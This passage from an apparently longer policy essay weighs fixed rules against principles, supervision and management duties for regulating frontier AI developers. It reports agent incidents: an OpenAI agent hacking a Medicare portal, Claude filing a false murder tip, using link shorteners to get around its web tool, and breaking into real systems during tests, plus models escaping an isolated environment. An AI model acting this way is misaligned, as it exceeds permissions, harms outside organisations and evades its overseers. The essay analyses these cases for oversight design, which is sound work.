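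The European Union is the first serious test. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office on 31 July 2026, two days before its powers took effect. The Commission can interview a company's employees during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Both would help it obtain the kind of information that Anthropic gave METR voluntarily.

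METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. By a rough calculation, the new team of 38 could do about 60 assessments of that size a year if each official works 44 weeks. If there are eight frontier developers and the office wants to examine each of the four dangers named in the Code of Practice twice a year at every developer, it would need 64 assessments, slightly more than the whole team could manage.

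The office also works on other matters, such as requirements to label AI-generated images. Not every new employee will be able to do METR's kind of analysis. Before the financial crisis, one American agency kept more than 30 staff at one large bank. The European team is not absurdly small for overseeing a few companies, but it has little time to spare for an unexpected incident.

### The FSA's mistake

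Critics can object to the whole proposal by pointing to the FSA, which had broad principles and legal powers but did not challenge Northern Rock. A government that puts principles into law before it has a capable regulator could repeat that failure with an industry it understands even less than banking.

The AI Office may also face political pressure like that on the FSA. McNeil describes the EU as a distant third in AI and keen to catch up with the United States and China, and reports that large European fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. An official who wants to challenge a developer's safety case may therefore have to consider European competitiveness and relations with the United States as well.

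The FSA assumed that a bank's managers could usually judge its risks, and it offered lighter supervision in return for good systems. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives are wrong, and they do not offer lighter supervision in return for good systems. They want officials to look closely at what developers do, outsiders to check important claims, and governments to treat hiring as urgent. They also think a regulator that could not assess a company's methods would have even more trouble writing detailed rules for them.

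This answers the objection that regulating by principles must mean light supervision, but it is less convincing about timing. A legislature can enact a principle in one sentence, but a regulator needs years to recruit experts and needs a budget that lasts through changes of government. Politicians can adopt the first recommendation, underfund the other two and still claim to have followed the plan. In the EU, developers had a year to settle into their own ways of complying before anyone could penalise them.

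Regulators also need a working relationship with the companies they oversee. Schuett and colleagues call collaboration "vital" because regulators have to learn from developers, but warn that industry may capture its regulator. Black argued that principles need trust before they can work. An AI regulator would have to be on good enough terms with developers to hear about problems early and independent enough to act on them, and hiring more people does not guarantee either.

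Outside experts could fill some of the gap while a regulator grows, but only if the law gives them access. METR needed Anthropic's consent, and a less cooperative company could have refused. The Commission could remove that obstacle by using its power to appoint experts to test a model.

### What the conclusion depends on

Some of these assumptions matter more than others. The main reasons to avoid detailed rules are that the risks are poorly understood and the safety practices are new, and the evidence for both is good, at least on how dangerous a model is. The proposal would still make sense if outsiders were as inventive as developers. Developers' wealth removes one objection to principles but isn't a reason to prefer them. Misaligned incentives and a shortage of expertise make both kinds of regulation harder.

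The case therefore depends mostly on the assumption that regulators can judge a developer's practices better than they can write rules for them. If that is wrong, Schuett and colleagues would consider a regime with more rules. But a regulator that cannot recognise a bad safety case is unlikely to write good detailed technical rules. It would be left with simple rules that take little expertise to check, and these would cover only some of the risks.

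The proposal also depends on a judgement that is not among the seven assumptions, about how much restriction is justified to prevent mistakes. Schuett and colleagues mention a limit on the computing power developers may use for training as one possible rule. Such a limit would be crude because it would stop some harmless models along with dangerous ones. Someone who expects mistakes to be small and correctable will find it too restrictive, but someone who thinks the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe may accept it because the risks are poorly understood.

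## Which frontier AI duties would work better as fixed rules?

A regulator can know exactly what it wants a developer to do without understanding the danger. For example, it could require a developer whose agent breaks into a website to tell the owner within three days, even if nobody knows why the agent did it. Such a rule stays useful if the regulator is wrong about the danger, whereas a rule that prescribes a particular safety test may not. On this reasoning, the best candidates for fixed rules are deadlines for reporting incidents, record-keeping, access for evaluators, minimum security standards and some conditions for halting work.

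Toner and Fist, policy researchers at CSET and the Center for a New American Security, drew similar distinctions after workshops in 2023. They thought governments could already require developers to report on their most advanced models. They considered security requirements nearly ready, because regulators could borrow standards from other kinds of software. But they thought it was too early to write specific tests of a model's dangers into law, because experts had not agreed on which tests to use.

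### The Medicare portal and the police tip site

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The last column of the table shows how long each stage would have taken if OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it.

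| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Actual days | Days with a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | 54 |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | 3 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 92 | 66 |

The delay angered Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

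Checking the facts is a good reason to delay a report, but a developer that would rather not report can give the same reason. With a fixed deadline, the regulator does not have to decide why the developer delayed. The rule can require a short notice within 72 hours and a full explanation later, so that the developer does not have to choose between speed and accuracy.

Anthropic's delay was almost as long. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police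 then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The delay did little harm because nobody had forwarded the tip to the police, but a more convincing one might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

### What a deadline cannot fix

A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time before discovery, which made up more than half of the Medicare delay. It can lengthen it, because a developer that does not search its logs has nothing to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and a company worried about deadlines and blame might prefer to skip such a review. But a deadline that started at the breach would have expired before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

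A deadline also doesn't help if the notice goes to the wrong place. OpenAI wrote to the agency's public inbox for reporting security flaws. Staff checked it once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. A rule can name the official who must receive the notice, but the government must then make sure someone is on duty to read it.

The two cases also show how hard it is to define an incident. A law that covered only unauthorised access to a computer would include the Medicare breach but probably not the false murder tip, since anyone may fill in a public form. A law that covered every action on an outside system that the developer did not intend would also include less serious events, such as the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its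 web tool. Urgent notices about events like that would soon make the serious ones hard to find, much as defensive reports from banks can hide useful warnings. A regulator could ask for urgent notice only when an agent affects somebody else's system or records, and accept a monthly summary of the rest.

### Records, access, security and halts

A requirement to keep records makes it possible to discover incidents months after they happen. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the company did not find until August because its July search had accidentally left out a set of transcripts. A developer that deleted its logs after six months could have lost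 the evidence before anyone looked for it.

The law could require developers to keep complete logs of AI agents' actions for, say, two years. The exact period is arbitrary, but the duty is easy to understand and check. Automatic logs also avoid one cause of defensive compliance, because no engineer has to decide whether to write down something embarrassing. However, the logs may contain customers' private data and would be valuable to a thief.

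Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, so outside scrutiny helped before METR had read anything. A fixed rule could give approved evaluators a set number of days with each new model, along with relevant logs and a version without its usual safeguards. The rule would not have to specify the tests, so evaluators could change their methods as models change. This partly addresses the fear that early rules will lock in weak tests. A developer could still comply grudgingly by providing slow access or unreadable files, and evaluators would need enough skill to notice.

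Minimum security is harder to write as a fixed rule. Toner and Fist listed existing standards for secure software development and information security, and practices such as hiring people to attack the company's systems. A regulator could require several of these now. But a certificate shows only that a company met the standard when somebody checked, and a standard written for ordinary software may not stop a government's hackers from stealing a frontier model. The minimum would need to be combined with a broader duty, such as a duty to match security to the value of what the company is protecting.

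A duty to halt requires a clear action, but its trigger is unclear. "Stop if the model becomes too dangerous" leaves the trigger entirely to judgement. It takes much less judgement to apply "Stop this series of tests if an agent reaches an outside system without permission, and do not resume until you have found out how". Legislators can also fix the procedure, such as who may order a halt and how long it lasts, while leaving officials to judge whether the danger justifies one.

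### Rules set by government

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go furthest towards fixed rules. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write their own rules. It alleges that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It adds that principles "alone seldom make for useful legislative text."

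Under ARI's detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers would still write safety frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for them and examiners would check compliance. Each framework would have to state in advance the conditions for stopping development or deployment. Developers would also report how far AI had automated their research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change.

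In an emergency, senior officials could halt a developer's work immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI contrasts this procedure with the practice of the Trump administration, which it accuses of regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Fixed procedures can therefore protect the public and also limit officials' power over developers.

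Three days is very little time to build a case. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one question at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. The government could meet ARI's deadline only if its examiners already understood the developer well, so even this rules-based plan relies on expert judgement. ARI also wants work to stop while anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate. Stopping is the cautious choice if a mistake could be disastrous, but the halt could last much longer than 72 hours and would give an examiner great power over a company in a hurry.

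ARI's rising floor should especially worry critics who fear weak tests. New standards could never offer less safety than earlier ones, which would stop developers from weakening their promises. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if advances in safety science kept the public equally well protected. But if the first standard relied on a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing, the regulator would have to show that a new test was at least as protective before switching to it, which is difficult when nobody can measure the protection well. Developers might meanwhile have to train their models to do well on a test that no longer matters.

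Toner and Fist suggested a slower route, in which developers would first report which tests they run and the government would turn some of them into requirements as the methods improved. This reduces the risk of requiring the wrong tests, but it leaves developers in charge of testing in the meantime. ARI's plan expires after nine years unless Congress renews it, which would at least force legislators to reconsider the whole scheme.

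### "Leashes" held by the developer

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue against relying mainly on fixed rules. They say a guardrail suits a road whose course is known, but AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for a regulator to mark out the safe route. They prefer a "leash", their name for management-based regulation. Auditors would examine each company's plan for controlling its risks, and a company with a bad record might need the regulator to approve its plan.

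Coglianese and Crum cite evidence from other industries. Toxic pollution fell in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and a duty to analyse food hazards reduced illness. These results are encouraging, but pollution and food poisoning happen often enough for a company to learn whether its plan is working. A developer trying to prevent a rare catastrophe gets much less feedback. Coglianese and Crum also want continuing oversight, so that the plans do not become a formality.

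The variety of AI's uses is a strong objection to a single design standard for every model, but a weaker one to a reporting deadline. An agent's developer can notify a victim within 72 hours regardless of whether the agent was testing software or researching medical spending. Coglianese and Crum accept that targeted rules can accompany management duties. They suggest, for example, that a chatbot might have to offer crisis line details when a user asks how to self-harm. They therefore disagree with ARI mainly about who should set the standards for a company's plan and how exact they should be.

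A management plan also depends on people to oversee the AI. Coglianese and Crum describe a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its human monitor was allegedly watching television on a phone. Human attention is even less dependable when a company runs billions of agent sessions. Software will have to do most of the monitoring, so the plan has to name the manager in charge and show that the software works.

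### Supervisors with wide discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills starts from the way governments oversee banks. Legislation would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. They could respond with informal advice, delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

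This lets officials learn before they write rules, and lets them act against dangers that no rule covers. They could also discover a powerful model that a company was using only internally. Wills thinks governments can begin with light supervision and increase it if they find serious risks or misconduct.

He also lists the drawbacks. Officials may use their discretion arbitrarily or defer to companies that could offer them much higher salaries. Overzealous officials may obstruct useful products, and companies may not know how to comply. Hackers may attack the regulator to steal developers' secrets. The FSA's supervision of Northern Rock showed that the quality of the supervisors matters at least as much as their legal authority.

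*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that officials should have the broad discretion supervision gives them only if supervision can achieve the aim, no other form of regulation can, and the aim matters more than the risks of that discretion. It concludes that frontier AI meets this test. But if the test applies to each duty separately, it supports some fixed rules. A clear deadline can get a victim notified without an official deciding what counts as prompt, whereas judging an unfamiliar safety case may well need discretion.

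### Red lines

A prohibition, or "red line", forbids something outright. The EU's AI Act already bans several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring and the scraping of facial images to build recognition tools. Supporters can argue that a company under commercial pressure has less room to negotiate over a ban, and that its employees can recognise a breach and report it. A ban may also be worthwhile if the harm it prevents would be irreversible, even if it forbids some harmless conduct.

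Coglianese and Crum object that blunt bans can fail to prevent the harm they target. If a regulator forbids developers to use race in a hiring model, the model might still discriminate by using postcodes instead. The ban could also stop developers from using the data they need to find the discrimination.

Some red lines are principles in practice. New York dropped a ban on releasing models that create an "unreasonable" risk, which would have left a court to decide what is unreasonable. A ban on agents being able to switch off their own monitoring is much closer to a rule, because an inspector can check an agent's permissions before anything goes wrong. A ban on agents escaping would also be clear, but a breach would be discovered only after an escape.

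### Four drafts of one duty

The choice of form matters most when somebody has to write the words. Suppose a regulator wants to stop agents from acting outside their test environments. It could draft the duty in four ways:

- **Fixed rule:** A developer must not test an agent's hacking skills on a machine that can reach the public internet.
- **Measurable limit:** A developer's agents must take no more than one unauthorised action on an outside system per million runs.
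- **Open principle:** A developer must take reasonable care that its agents act only where they have permission.
- **Management duty:** A developer must identify how its agents could act outside a test, control those risks, and submit a safety case before testing begins.

| Draft | Box-ticking | Evasion | Defensive compliance | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Sign a form saying the connection is off without trying it | Call the test "training" | Stop running realistic tests | Which runs took place and what their machines could reach |
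| Measurable limit | Run a quick scan and report the count | Add millions of trivial runs to lower the rate | Keep a weak scan because a better one would find more | How many cases the scan misses |
| Open principle | Copy the words into a policy and train staff on it | Argue that telling the agent to behave was enough | Collect legal opinions and avoid searching old logs | What good containment looks like at other developers |
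| Management duty | Fill in a template | Leave a contractor's systems out of the safety case | List every conceivable hazard so that nobody can allege an omission | Whether the argument is sound and matches the real set-up |

The fixed rule would have covered Anthropic's four break-ins. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner, which had connected the machines to the internet by mistake. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. Someone could have found the error by trying to open a web page from inside the test.

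The same rule would not have prevented OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so OpenAI could have passed an inspection that morning. The rule would not have covered the Medicare agent either, because it was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test.

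A broader rule could ban internet access in every evaluation. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which shows that a developer can do this at least temporarily. But many customers want agents that work on the internet. A permanent ban would make it harder to find out how these agents behave there, so some failures would first appear when customers use them.

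Whether a developer appears to meet the measurable limit depends on how well it searches. Suppose its agents complete 10 million runs and its scan finds nine unauthorised actions, under the limit of ten. The regulator secretly adds records of 50 invented cases to the logs, and the scan finds only 30 of them. If the scan misses real cases at the same rate, there were probably about 15, which is over the limit. Without the planted records, the developer would have appeared to comply. The count also gives the same weight to a false tip in a spam folder and a break-in at a hospital.

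The open principle covers every incident described here, including any that a drafter would not have imagined. Its weakness is that the regulator has to show what reasonable care required. After the incidents of 2026, the regulator could point to known precautions, such as testing the connection and searching the logs. Before then, a developer could have argued that few others did more.

Under the management duty, Anthropic would have had to explain why it trusted its partner's test environment. A good examiner would have asked for evidence that the machines were offline, but a poor one might have accepted the partner's written assurance, as TSB's chief information officer accepted his supplier's. The safety case could then have made everyone more confident in the test environment even though it was connected to the internet.

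### Putting the drafts together

A layered duty would use each form where it works best. The open principle would come first and would apply to all agent runs, including training, internal use and work by contractors. Changing a run's label would then achieve nothing. The developer would have to manage the risk and write a safety case for its most dangerous tests, such as those that remove a model's safeguards. Both duties would have a few fixed rules beneath them:

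- Block outside connections unless a named manager has approved them, and test the block from inside before each series of tests.
- Keep complete logs for two years and scan them within 30 days of each run.
- Notify the regulator and the affected organisation within 72 hours of finding an unauthorised action on an outside system, and explain the cause later.
- Pause the tests concerned until the cause is known and the developer has dealt with it.

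The regulator would treat the limit of one action per million runs as a warning sign instead of a legal threshold. Developers would then have less reason to dilute the rate or keep a weak scan, and the regulator could still plant fake escapes to test the scan.

With this in place, OpenAI would have found the Medicare breach by 19 July and sent notice by 22 July, 50 days earlier than it did, provided the scan detected the breach. Anthropic's January break-in would probably not have happened, because the connection test would have exposed the mistake. The models that attacked Hugging Face might still have escaped through the unknown flaw. But their developer would have had to look for the escape, report it and stop similar tests, and the regulator could have asked whether the safety case covered such a flaw.

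Evaluators need the same rules. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent while the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, so government testers can have accidents too. A law that covered only developers would leave out some of the people who deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour.

Even with layering, a developer may be tempted to test the connection, file its logs and then claim that it has done everything the principle requires. ARI would prevent this by denying safe harbour to companies that comply, so a firm that followed every rule could still be at fault. This would also restore the uncertainty that makes firms defensive. ARI's plan reduces that problem by promising not to penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone and by protecting developers that correct filing errors in good faith. The regulator could still act on the breach itself,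 but the developer would have less to fear from reporting it.

The regulator also needs different skills for each layer. A junior official can check that a notice met its deadline or that two years of logs exist. Planting realistic escapes takes technical skill, and judging the safety case takes more. If the government fails to hire experts who can do this work, developers will still file notices and keep records under the fixed rules, but nobody at the regulator will be able to tell whether a developer's account of an escape is right.
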